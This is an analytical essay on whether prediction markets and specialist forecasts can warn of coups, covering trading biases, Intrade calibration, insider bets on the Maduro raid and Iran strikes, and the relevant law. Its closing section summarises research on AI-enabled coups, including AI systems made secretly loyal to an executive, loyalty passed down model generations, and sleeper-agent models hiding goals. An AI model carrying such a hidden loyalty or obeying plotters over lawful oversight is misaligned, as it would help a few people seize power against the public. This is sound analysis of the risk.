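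Let $v$ be the value of a dollar promised in the event of a collapse, compared with a dollar promised if there isn't one. It combines the chance of payment with what the money would then be worth. A dollar spent on Yes brings an expected $qv/p$, and a dollar spent on No brings $(1-q)/(1-p)$. A trader is indifferent between them when

$$p = \frac{qv}{qv + 1 - q}$$

Suppose a trader puts the chance of dictatorship at 10%, thinks there is a 70% chance that the exchange would still pay, and expects money to be worth 70% of its present value. Then $v$ is 0.49 and the fair price is about 5 cents. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will get about half the trader's estimate.

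The bias can also be upward. Someone who expects to flee the country after a takeover might need a dollar then more than a dollar now. If $v$ were 2, the same 10% risk would justify a price of 18 cents.

How far $v$ falls below 1 depends on the event. If a government weakens the courts over several years, exchanges will probably go on paying, so $v$ stays near 1. In a civil war or a violent coup, they might not. Kalshi's own clearing house holds customers' money in separate accounts under federal oversight, according to Cash App's *Disclosure*. That is ordinarily good protection, but if someone seized power, the regulator might answer to them.

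Contract rules can also favour whoever takes power, legitimately or not. Polymarket's main contract on the 2024 US presidential election was to settle when the Associated Press, Fox and NBC all named the same winner. If they didn't, Fortune (2024) reported, it would pay out on whoever was inaugurated. In that case, after a successful self-coup, the contract would have paid traders who backed the usurper instead of those who backed the voters' choice.

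The two biases don't cancel out. Suppose a contract on dictatorship within four years costs 5 cents and earns no interest, and $v$ is 0.49. As before, nobody gains by buying No, and buying Yes makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 12%, so the price is consistent with any estimate from zero to 12%. If the exchange paid 4% interest, the range would narrow to between 5% and 10%. The upper end would stay well above the price because interest doesn't reduce traders' doubt that they could collect their winnings.

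This weakens Tyler Cowen's invitation to pessimists to bet, which depends on $v$ being close to 1. The price he cited is more reliable because it was near 50 cents, where the cost of waiting deters both sides about equally, and the exchange pays interest. It is decent evidence that traders expected a competitive election, but an election can be competitive despite a good deal of democratic erosion.

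### What Intrade's prices turned out to mean

Page and Clemen tested their theory on the exchange Intrade, using 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and early 2007. Most of the markets lasted longer than a month. They grouped linked markets, such as those on rival candidates in one election, and drew ten trades from each group so that the busiest groups would not dominate.

Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The gap between price and frequency was larger in political markets, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%, so a political contract at 20 cents overstated the chance by about nine points. Prices were less accurate more than 100 days before settlement than later, as the theory predicts.

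Both Maresca and *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, the March 2026 post that favours experts over markets, put the measured bias at 4.7 to 10.9 points for markets with over 100 days to run. Page and Clemen report no such range. The 4.7 is the bias at 20 cents across all markets, however long they had to run. The 10.9 looks like the frequency of political events priced at 20 cents, misread as a bias.

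The study has two limits as evidence about coups. Intrade's longest market ran for 649 days, so the data don't cover events four years away. And prices close to zero seemed roughly accurate, although the theory implies that nobody should trade at them so far ahead. Page and Clemen suspect that the people who do are gambling or trying to move the price that others see. A price of 2 or 3 cents may therefore be about right, although nobody has explained why.

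Paying traders interest may not fully remove the bias. Intrade paid it on balances above $20,000, and the long-range bias persisted, though perhaps too few traders qualified. Part of the bias probably isn't caused by the wait for settlement. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied bets on a day's highest temperature and found that long shots were too expensive mainly when settlement was further off. The interest lost in daily markets is trivial, so the cause may instead be that traders know less early on and their estimates lean towards the middle.

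### Specialists asked about the next 25 years

People can give a probability without locking up any money. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reports the longest test of such forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

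Nuclear specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others (lower is better). Knowing the true overall frequency in advance and forecasting it every time would have scored about 0.08. When specialists put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just raising more alarms. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, against about 0.13 for the overall frequency. Both groups had some skill there, but the specialists did no better than the others.

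Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons but underestimated border changes, so the pessimism of Bright Line Watch's panel isn't universal among experts.

One common mistake was about how risk accumulates. If the chance of an event is $f$ in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance over $T$ periods is

$$1 - (1-f)^T$$

A constant 10% risk every five years becomes 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. People whose first forecast was 10% or more mostly raised their forecasts for later dates by less than a constant risk would imply, though nuclear specialists came closest. A panel that gives a low probability of a self-coup by 2029 may likewise give too low a probability for 2045, even if it judges the near-term risk well.

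A nuclear programme takes years and leaves reactors and test sites for specialists to study. Borders often change through war or the breakdown of a state, which can depend on a few people's decisions. A seizure of power seems more like a border change. That is a reason to expect specialists to forecast coups less well than proliferation, though it is only an analogy. The samples were also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

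The study can't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Even with a finer scale, the Brier score would hardly reward the distinction. If the event happens, someone who said 1% scores 0.98 and someone who said 5% scores 0.90. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, which is $-\ln f$ when the event happens, where $f$ is the forecast probability. The two forecasters then score 4.6 and 3.0, so the one who said 1% gets a much heavier penalty.

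In their data on nuclear war, specialists in 1997 put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and non-specialists put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened. If one had, they would have scored worse, and their record on other questions would have given no warning of it.

### Nine questions about American democracy

An argument on the Effective Altruism Forum applied these ideas, mostly badly. In October 2025, *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* collected nine forecasts. A follow-up post in March 2026 reported that the forecasts had changed by a median of 3 points, while experts' ratings had fallen by 14 points. It attributed the difference to the cost of waiting.

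Four of the nine October figures in the later post differ from those in the original.

| Question and site | October 2025, original post | October 2025, later post | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump seriously attempts a third term (Manifold) | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Trump, if elected in 2024, attempts a third term (Manifold) | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| Trump wins the 2028 election (Polymarket) | 3% | 3% | 2% |
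| Trump keeps executive power past 2028 (Metaculus) | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| *The Economist* stops classing the US as a democracy before 2030 (Metaculus) | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| US still a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term (Manifold) | 61% | 69% | 40% |
| Trump's second term ends "democracy as we know it" (Manifold) | 48% | 26% | 23% |
| Second US civil war before 2031 (Metaculus) | 4% | 3% | 3% |
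| US civil war before 2030 (Manifold) | 13% | 13% | 8% |

With the original figures, the median change is 5 points. Six of the nine forecasts became more reassuring, two became more alarming, and one stayed the same. A critic in the comments noticed that the market on the end of democracy fell by half.

The biggest problem with the argument is its dates, which show that the contrast the post tries to explain didn't exist. The 14-point fall in the experts' rating was over by April 2025, months before the market figures begin. According to Bright Line Watch, the rating rose from 54 in September 2025 to 57 in the survey of February and March 2026, so the experts, like most of the forecasts, had become slightly less worried.

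The critic was also right that a rating isn't a probability. If everyone had expected a bad year followed by a partial recovery, the rating would still drop when the bad year came, but the chance of democracy ending by 2030 need not change, because nobody would have learned anything new. The two series don't show how to convert 14 points on one scale into points on the other.

The savings-account argument does not fully apply to any of the nine questions. Three were on Metaculus, where forecasters stake no money, and five were on Manifold, which uses play money. The ninth, a real-money contract on Trump winning in 2028, is among those on which Polymarket pays 4%. Manifold's players have a weaker version of the problem, since those who want a bigger balance will prefer bets that settle soon, but the site long eased it with loans.

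The objection about direction is also right. The cost of waiting pushes low prices up, so it would make a 3% forecast too high, whereas the post treats such forecasts as too low. Traders' doubts about being paid could make a price too low, but the post doesn't rely on them, and they hardly matter on sites that don't use real money.

The post's point about wording is better supported. The largest change in its figures was on whether the US would still be a liberal democracy, and its writers attribute an 18-point drop to a suggested change in the resolution criteria, which would explain most of the fall from the original 61%. Even so, the traders at 61% were probably too hopeful. V-Dem scored the US at 0.57 for 2025, its lowest since 1965, as Pew Research Center (2026) reports, and moved the country down from liberal to electoral democracy, according to the Institute for American Values' *US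 Democracy Is Backsliding, 3 Separate Reports Say*. V-Dem could still upgrade the US before Trump's term ends. People who follow V-Dem's methods would have had an advantage, partly because the question is about what V-Dem's own experts will say.

### Play money, real money and no money

The March 2026 post also claims that Manifold's long-range forecasts are more accurate because people bet play money more freely. It gives no evidence, and the two civil-war questions suggest otherwise. In October 2025, Manifold gave 13% for a war before 2030 and Metaculus gave 4% for one before 2031, although the longer period should have the higher probability. Part of the difference comes from Metaculus's stricter definition. However, a former top-ranked Manifold trader, commenting on the October post, called the site's markets on these topics very biased and complained that some depend on their author's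 opinion of whether democracy is over.

Play money still has advantages. Anyone can open a market at little cost, so there are more markets, and players care less about a long wait. Real money makes careless betting expensive but introduces both biases described above. Metaculus suffers from too little effort. Only 33 people contributed to the 25% forecast about *The Economist*.

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compares traders' bets with their stated beliefs. Before each trade on a geopolitical event, participants had to rate its likelihood from 0 to 100. The researchers found surprising value in "just asking" for these estimates. If that holds for distant events, where bets are least informative, an exchange could learn more by asking its traders for a probability than by waiting for them to correct the price.

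One comment on the October post quotes a leading Manifold forecaster who would put the chance of an authoritarian takeover above 5% only after seeing open defiance of the Supreme Court or, at the very least, the end of the Senate filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills. Exchanges could offer contracts lasting a few months on either event. Waiting for the payout would then cost traders very little, and the exchange would very probably still exist to pay them.

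## Whether secret plans show up in prices, and soon enough

Even a contract that settles within months can warn of a plot only if somebody who knows about it trades. Insiders apparently traded during the Cold War, because shares in certain companies rose after governments secretly decided to overthrow foreign leaders, often weeks before the coup. On today's prediction markets, suspected insiders have bet ahead of several military operations, but most did so only in the last few hours.

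### Shares that rose after secret decisions

In the 1950s, 1960s and early 1970s, the CIA tried to overthrow several governments that had seized property from foreign companies. A new regime would probably return the property, so shareholders stood to gain from a coup. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, asked whether share prices rose only when the coup happened or as soon as officials secretly approved it.

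They started from a list of 22 CIA operations and kept those in which the agency had tried to change a country's government, the planning papers were no longer secret, and that government had expropriated a company with publicly traded shares. That left Iran (1953), Guatemala (1954), Congo (1960–61), Cuba (1961) and Chile (1973).

The papers provided the dates of 22 secret events. Most were approvals by a president, prime minister, minister or intelligence chief, or grants of at least $1 million. Five were decisions to cancel an operation or scale it back. One was the killing of the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba in January 1961, which the public did not learn about for nearly a month.

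Shares move for many reasons, so the researchers measured abnormal returns. For each company they estimated how its shares usually responded to the overall market and to three other broad patterns, such as small companies doing better than large ones. The abnormal return is the part of a day's gain or loss that these leave unexplained. In simplified form,

$$R_{ft} = \beta_f X_t + \gamma E_{ft} + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

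where $R_{ft}$ is the return on company $f$'s shares on day $t$, $X_t$ stands for the broad patterns, $\beta_f$ for the company's usual response to them, and $\varepsilon_{ft}$ for chance. $E_{ft}$ is zero on ordinary days. For $k$ days from a secret approval it equals the company's exposure, which is the value of the seized property divided by the company's market value. After a cancellation it has a minus sign. The abnormal return over the $k$ days is then $k\gamma$ for a company with an exposure of 100%.

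Shares in a fully exposed company would have gained 9.4% over four days and 13.4% over sixteen. Real companies were much less exposed, at 18% on average, so the typical four-day gain was about 1.6%. The table gives the estimates for a fully exposed company in each country.

| Target | Four days after a secret approval | Sixteen days after | First day of the new government | Days from the last secret event to the coup |
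|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 7% | 20% | 7% | 35 |
| Guatemala | 17% | 19% | 23% | 61 |
| Congo | 23% | 26% | 9% | 18 |
| Chile | 2% | 1% | 6% | 22 |
| Cuba | −1% | 1% | −5% (last day of the failed invasion) | 75 |

The figures for Iran, Guatemala and Congo each depend on a single company (Anglo-Iranian Oil, United Fruit and the Belgian mining firm Union Minière), and those for Chile after the approvals are too small to distinguish from zero. Still, the combined result is hard to attribute to luck, because returns were above their usual median after 18 of the 22 events, which would happen by chance about once in 300 tries. When Dube and colleagues shifted all the dates by five to 40 days in either direction, the effect disappeared. When they dropped every day the New York Times had mentioned the country and its leader, the effect grew to 12.5%.

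The cancellations are the most convincing evidence. Within four days of a secret decision to call off or scale back a coup, a fully exposed company's shares fell by 11.7%. Public alarm about a government can't easily explain that fall, though it might explain why shares rose when officials approved a coup.

Secret approvals also moved the shares more than the coups did. In Iran, three approvals each raised the shares 13.6% over 13 days, for a compounded gain of 47% ($1.136^3 - 1$). The first day of the new government added only 7%. Across the four successful coups, approvals accounted for roughly three times as much of the gain as the coups themselves.

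Cuba is the exception, and the study offers two explanations. The United States was so openly hostile to Fidel Castro that traders may already have assumed an invasion was coming, or they may have expected it to fail. The fall of about 5% in share prices at the end of the Bay of Pigs invasion suggests that some shareholders had hoped it would succeed.

The researchers could not tell who traded, but insiders had enough contact with companies to pass on information. The CIA met regularly with American companies that had interests in Chile. ITT, a telephone company whose board included a former CIA director, offered the agency $1 million to overthrow President Salvador Allende.

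### Why nobody could read the signal at the time

These prices moved weeks or months before the coups, far earlier than anything from the betting sites, but a government watching them would have learned very little. Over the four days after a secret approval, Union Minière gained about 7.6%, United Fruit 2.4% and Anglo-Iranian 2.3%. If returns roughly follow a bell curve, the study's figures for each share's normal daily movement imply that Anglo-Iranian would rise by 2.3% or more in about 18 of the 62 four-day stretches in a year of ordinary trading. United Fruit would match or exceed its gain in about nine, and Union Minière in about five.

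Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, had the most to gain from a warning, but he would have seen a rise like this every few weeks, with no way to know which one mattered. The economists could find the signal only because they knew from declassified papers which days to average. They also needed 22 events in five countries, and no target government had more than six of them.

Another limit is that a company's share price responds to everything that affects the company. United Fruit had lost property in both Guatemala and Cuba, so a rise could have come from news about either, or from a good harvest. Most plots would not show up in share prices, because no listed company stands to gain in an obvious way. In a prediction market, by contrast, the price of a contract on whether a named leader will fall by a given date responds to little besides the chance of that happening.

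### The soldier and the Maduro contracts

Before dawn on 3 January 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. It resembled a coup in that a small group secretly planned to remove a leader, but it was not one, because the soldiers were foreign. Anyone could bet on his removal.

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, Master Sergeant Gannon Ken Van Dyke helped plan the raid from about 8 December and had access to classified details. He opened a Polymarket account around 26 December and began betting the next day. He staked $33,034 in about 13 bets on outcomes such as "Maduro out" and US forces in Venezuela by 31 January, and made a profit of $409,881. (The department dates the last bet to 26 January, more than three weeks after the raid, which must be an error.) Van Dyke pleaded not guilty (Charalambous 2026,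 *Tentative trial date set for soldier*).

If the allegations are true, the secret took about 19 days to reach the market, and the first bets were small. Al Jazeera's *US soldier charged with using Polymarket to bet on Nicolas Maduro abduction* describes a bet of $96 around 27 December and one of about $1,323 on 30 December, so most of the money seems to have been bet in the last four days.

Van Dyke's large profit shows how little warning the prices gave. He collected about $443,000, including his stakes, and paid on average 7 or 8 cents for each dollar of it. Other traders were still selling to him as if the raid were very unlikely. If his buying had pushed the price to 60 cents early on, Maduro's guards might have noticed, and he would have made far less. Insiders who want to profit therefore have a strong reason to avoid moving the price.

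For the market to warn the guards, they would have had to recognize a few small purchases as a sign of a coming raid. Press and social media reports of unusual trading appeared only after the raid. The Justice Department says Van Dyke also asked Polymarket to delete his account after the raid.

### An hour before the strikes on Iran

The bets before American attacks on Iran were larger and later. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, and Polymarket had contracts on whether it would do so by particular dates. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit that investigates corruption using public data, reconstructs the trading in *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). Eight accounts placed winning bets at long odds on the contracts for 21, 22 and 23 June, mostly in the hours before the bombing, and made $1.8 million in total. Prices on all three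 contracts jumped at the same time, hours before the strike. An American attack was a reasonable guess because Israel was already bombing Iran, but the Americans had sent decoy bombers to hide the timing.

In February 2026, Israeli prosecutors charged two people with using military secrets to bet on Polymarket during the same war, according to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*. One account had placed seven bets, including one on whether Israel would attack on a particular Friday.

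The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, a Saturday, when most financial markets were closed. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) found six new accounts that made about $1.2 million on a contract that paid out if the strikes came by that day. One account first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. In *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, Overton and Pan (2026) found large sums going into such bets between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, shortly before the strikes began at 06:15. An hour might be enough to move a leader to a shelter, if someone in Tehran was watching the market and believed what they saw, but it would not be enough to do much about a coup.

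A longer leak can leave no trace in the price. *伊朗战争相关预测市场异常交易累计4500万美元*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn about a Bloomberg analysis, reports that a new account began betting on 2 June 2026 that the United States and Iran would sign a permanent peace deal by 15 June. The price then implied a 14% chance. The account kept buying until 13 June, yet the price was 12% when Pakistan's prime minister announced a deal the next day. Within six hours it was above 80%. Some of the article's figures are inconsistent, since a payout of $1.5 million and a profit of $370,000 imply a much higher average purchase price than the ones it quotes. But if the account did have inside information, the price didn't reflect it in the 12 days before the announcement.

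Informed traders have several reasons to bet late. The Collective points out that political plans can change at the last minute, so even a well-informed person may hold back. Buying early also ties up money. And exchanges now reward knowledge of the exact day. In the Collective's sample of 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, Yes cost 10 cents on average when the contract covered a single day, and 43 cents when it covered more than a week. At those prices, a correct $1,000 bet makes a profit of $9,000 on a single-day contract and about $1,300 on a longer one. Someone who knows the month of an attack but not the day therefore has less reason to trade.

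Researchers who look for leaks after an event know when it happened and which way a leak would have moved the price. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a proposal for scoring leaks in prediction markets, describes a substantial gap between identifying leaks afterwards and detecting them live. Even measuring leaks afterwards is difficult. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) tried to score 18 markets on the Iran conflict and had all the data it needed for only one.

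### 152 wallets, chosen partly for winning

Polymarket's international site records every bet on a public blockchain under a wallet address, without a name. In its April report, the Collective used these records to study longshot bets, which it defines as at least $2,500 staked within an hour at a price of 35 cents or less. Across the whole site, 14% of these bets won. In markets on military and defence, 52% won, although these prices imply a success rate of at most 35%.

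That is a large gap, but it overstates how often bettors had secret information. Several contracts can pay out on a single event, as the three on the June 2025 strike did, so the bets are not independent. The report also finds that winning longshots outnumber losing ones in most of the twelve hours before military markets close, but it counts those hours back from the moment Polymarket settles the contract. A market closes early because the event has happened, so every cheap Yes bet in its final hours wins, whether the buyer had a secret, a hunch or the first news report.

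In August 2026, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective followed this up with *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, which covers 78,496 longshot bets by 12,355 wallets. The Collective labels 556 of these wallets "Orcas", the ones it considers most likely to belong to insiders. Of these, 152 were active in military markets and together won more than $8 million.

The press release *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* defines an Orca as a wallet that bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75% of its longshots. Because winning is part of the definition, the 152 Orcas' average success rate of about 97% can't be evidence that they had inside information. If 1,000 people each made one longshot bet at a fair price of 25 cents, about 250 would win, each with a perfect record in one type of market, and the 750 losers would be left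 out of the group.

The rule inflates their profits in the same way. Someone who wins 75% of equal bets at 35 cents gets back $0.75/0.35$, or $2.14 for every dollar staked, a gain of 114%. The same win rate at lower prices would gain more. The Collective reports that Orcas earned 132% on average while large professional traders lost 2%, but most of that difference follows from how it picked the Orcas.

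The April report allows a rough estimate of how many perfect records come from luck. Among wallets that made longshot bets on public votes and approval ratings, where there is little to know in advance, 11% had a perfect or nearly perfect record. In markets on decisions by armies, governments and central banks, 18% did. If the 11% is all luck, then luck could account for about three-fifths of such records in the second group. If the same proportion held for the 152 wallets, about 60 of them would need another explanation. That could be too low, because military markets may well have a higher proportion of insiders than the second group as a whole.

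Some of the evidence doesn't depend on whether the bets won. More than half of the Orcas made their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account. That fits an insider who joined to use one secret, but also a casual gambler who joined because a war was in the news. A better test would select wallets by traits visible before the result, such as a new account and a large bet on a single topic, and then count how many won. The profile also misses people who build up their positions slowly, which is why Van Dyke is not among the 152.

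Other counts need the same check. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* reports one firm's finding that suspected insiders won 98% of their bets. Mitts and Ofir identified more than 210,000 suspicious bets, of which nearly 70% won, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. These win rates are weaker evidence of insider trading if winning helped to make a bet count as suspicious. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises another group's study, which dealt with luck more directly by comparing traders' results with those of randomised trades. That study found 1,950 accounts, out of 1.72 million, that may have traded on secret information.

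The Collective's most useful finding for early warning is that Orcas usually bet first around major military events, and large traders and automated accounts then followed. Before the June 2025 strikes, one automated account followed an Orca's bet with $200,000 and one large trader followed with $100,000. Copying turns a small leak into a larger price movement, and the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* warns in its online summary that foreign intelligence services can watch it too. That is a danger if the secret is a lawful military operation, but it would be the market's greatest benefit if the secret were a coup against an elected government.

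### What plotters would do about it

Coup plotters might leave less trace in prices than the people who planned these raids. A coup depends on a few officers who could be executed if it failed, whereas a foreign military operation needs many staff, most of whom would lose nothing. A profit of $400,000 is also small next to control of a country, and Van Dyke's arrest in April showed that Polymarket traders can be identified. Self-coups can involve even fewer people, and most of Yoon Suk Yeol's ministers would have had only minutes, if that, to trade on his plan for martial law.

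The price of a contract on a coup would also be easy to distort. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 87% of contracts on the American midterm elections had attracted less than $10,000. In 69% of these small markets, a $100 order would have moved the price by 5 cents or more. Few contracts on a coup in Guinea-Bissau would attract more interest than contracts on an American congressional race.

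A subsidy would make the price harder to move, but only up to a point. Take the market described earlier, in which the sponsor's setting $b$ is $10,000. Suppose that insiders have pushed the price from 2% to 50%, and the plotters push it back down to hide the warning. If the coup happens, they lose

$$b\ln\frac{0.50}{0.02} \approx 3.2\,b$$

or about $32,000, which people who now control a treasury can easily afford. If the coup never happens, they make about $6,700. Well-informed traders could keep buying, but each would have to risk more money against an opponent who doesn't mind losing.

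Others would want to push the price up. Plotters could do so to win over wavering officers, and a president could buy coup contracts and then use the price as an excuse to arrest opponents. Because wallets are anonymous, the public could not tell whether the buyer was a frightened aide or the president's own office. A real warning could also backfire, because plotters who see the price rise may decide to act sooner.

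Before a contract can pay out, someone has to decide what happened. The Iranian peace contract was disputed for three days before Polymarket ruled Yes, even though a prime minister had publicly announced the agreement. Bets worth $345 million were awaiting the decision, according to a Wallstreetcn headline. After a coup, the new rulers may control the official statements and newsrooms that a contract's rules rely on, and they can threaten reporters. They would also have an interest in the ruling, because a payout on "an attempted coup" would amount to a public finding that they broke the law.

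### What the law allows

American prosecutors have had to prosecute the Maduro bets under laws written mainly for commodity markets. The Commodity Exchange Act forbids deceptive schemes in connection with futures and swaps (DLA Piper, 2026). It also forbids federal employees to use certain nonpublic government information for personal gain in such trades, according to Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the Act, also sued Van Dyke. This was its first insider-trading case over event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026).

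Much depends on whether a bet on a leader's fall is a "swap". The CFTC says the Maduro contract was one because his removal could have had economic consequences, for example for oil prices. Lawyers for Van Dyke, the soldier charged over the trades, answer that geopolitical bets are not swaps and that the Commodity Exchange Act therefore does not apply (DeFi Rate, *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*). They also question whether military secrets count as property under fraud law (Hughes Hubbard, *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case*). In August prosecutors urged the judge in the criminal case to reject the motion to dismiss (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026). The swap question is now left for the trial (Tupikova, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*,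 2026), which is due to open in New York on 7 December 2026.

If the defence wins that argument, the Act would probably not cover bets on a coup either. Even if the defence loses, the ban on using government secrets applies to American federal employees, so it would not cover a colonel in another country who bets on his own coup.

The Senate has also banned its members and staff from prediction markets, according to 杨. Golden recounts that in April, on the day the Associated Press reported well-timed bets on a ceasefire with Iran, the White House warned its staff against trading on private information. In March, Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen secrets or illegal tips, and trading by anyone who can influence the result. Those rules are hard to enforce on its international site, which doesn't ask customers who they are. Its rival Kalshi requires government identification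 and has added employment checks for some markets, according to *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026).

Whether such contracts should exist is still an open question. A complaint from two senators ended the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market in 2003, before anyone had traded on it. Private exchanges now offer bets on war every day, and Quartz reports that more than $529 million was traded on the timing of the 2026 strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader. The cancelled market was in some ways better designed for early warning. Its contracts would have covered a whole quarter, rewarding people who knew something weeks ahead, and the government would have been the customer for the forecasts.

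Several bills were before Congress in April 2026. The Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act would stop federal officials and their staff from trading on government matters while holding nonpublic information. The BETS OFF Act would ban bets on government actions, war, terrorism, assassination and any event whose outcome an individual could know or control. The Collective prefers this broader approach because investigations take months, while copycats act within hours. Wallstreetcn reported in June that the CFTC had published draft rules that would exempt betting on elections.

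A ban like the one in the BETS OFF Act would cover almost any contract on a coup or a self-coup, since a few people control whether either happens. Sites such as Metaculus could keep posting questions about coups and self-coups because nobody there stakes money. But without money at stake, a general's driver who has noticed late-night meetings would have little to gain by answering.

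## What forecasters say about seizing power with AI

Hints of a coup can leak through the people the plot relies on, such as a general's driver. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could make most such people unnecessary, and that the danger extends to established democracies. The report was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI strategy. A few panels, forecasting sites and individuals have made numerical forecasts of related events, but hardly any of an AI-enabled coup itself.

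### Why fewer people would need to join

In Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from August 2025, Davidson explained ordinary coups with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army is with them. If nobody objects, each soldier concludes that the others have accepted the coup, and a minority can take over even if most of the army preferred the old government.

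Davidson thinks plotters could seize power during a constitutional crisis if 10% of the country's military robots secretly obeyed them and the other 90% did nothing. The plotters would not have to win anyone over first, which is when human plots tend to leak.

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. This was far beyond the systems of April 2025. If such an AI needed only as much computing as a human brain, they estimate that one company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of it by 2030. Because copies don't sleep, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

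A leader could openly demand AI that obeys them. In one of the report's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots follow the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The robots would then follow some illegal orders. Davidson told Filan that current American law might allow robots that simply follow the president.

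A chief executive who had replaced most of a company's staff with obedient AI systems could instead order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass that loyalty on to the one it designs, eventually including the robots that the army buys. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

Or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves. Once AI can improve itself, one company might pull far ahead, and its executives or some government officials might restrict access on security grounds. They could then develop weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle, or hack into the army's existing robots. They could also use the AI for more traditional plotting, such as finding weaknesses in a constitution.

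These routes would leave different traces. A president who wants obedient robots has to seek them through budgets, contracts and court cases, so this route would look more like democratic backsliding than a plot. Davidson's term "executive coup" covers both self-coups and the end of a long decline like Venezuela's. A secret loyalty built into an AI system might be known only to the person who ordered it.

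### Power without a coup

In December 2025, Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that power could concentrate without anyone needing to break the law, through a mixture of deliberate power grabs, the loss of ordinary people's economic leverage, and damage to their ability to understand what is happening.

In her illustration, America still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems. Big technology companies run these systems, which favour candidates friendly to the companies. Most people don't have jobs, so they vote for whoever offers the best handouts, and many are content because they're getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

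Forecasting questions about coups, martial law or cancelled elections would resolve No throughout this scenario. V-Dem's expert ratings might fall, but only if the experts noticed that properly run elections no longer decided much.

Qureshi doubted that people who had fought for the vote would give it up. Hadshar agreed that Americans would keep the vote but worried that it would stop mattering. Qureshi also pointed out that earlier totalitarian regimes had fallen. Hadshar replied that Nazi Germany lost a war to its rivals and the Soviet Union lost a competition with them, whereas a single dominant power would have no rivals. She added that several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent deal to divide the world's resources, though she wasn't sure this would be technically possible.

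Hadshar thinks that badly biased AI systems might do little harm, because people would stop using them. She worries more about systems that are useful and slightly biased, since journalists and judges may need AI to keep up with events. Much of her argument therefore depends on how capable AI becomes. She said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at the level of late 2025.

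### Could anyone get away with it?

Scott Alexander finds the scenario in which an AI company seizes power hard to believe. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he wrote that the plot would have to involve the chief executive, several people who train the AI, and the security staff who should notice unauthorised changes to its values. He compared it to a hospital boss persuading doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors, a kind of conspiracy that is rare and difficult.

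Davidson and colleagues assume that AI systems have already taken over the jobs of these potential conspirators. They and Alexander disagree mostly about timing. Alexander is probably right if human engineers still check each new model when models become good enough to help with a coup. But if a company has already handed the checking to AI systems that follow the chief executive's orders, the chief executive can act alone.

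Davidson conceded to Filan that a secret loyalty would be very hard to hide in today's unreliable models. Even with later models, someone might develop a better test years after release, run it on a stored copy, and expose the company. For most of the period in which AI is advancing quickly, a company might conclude that it would probably be found out. The army is another obstacle, because it will use hundreds of different AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and contractors and security officers will check all of them for foreign sabotage.

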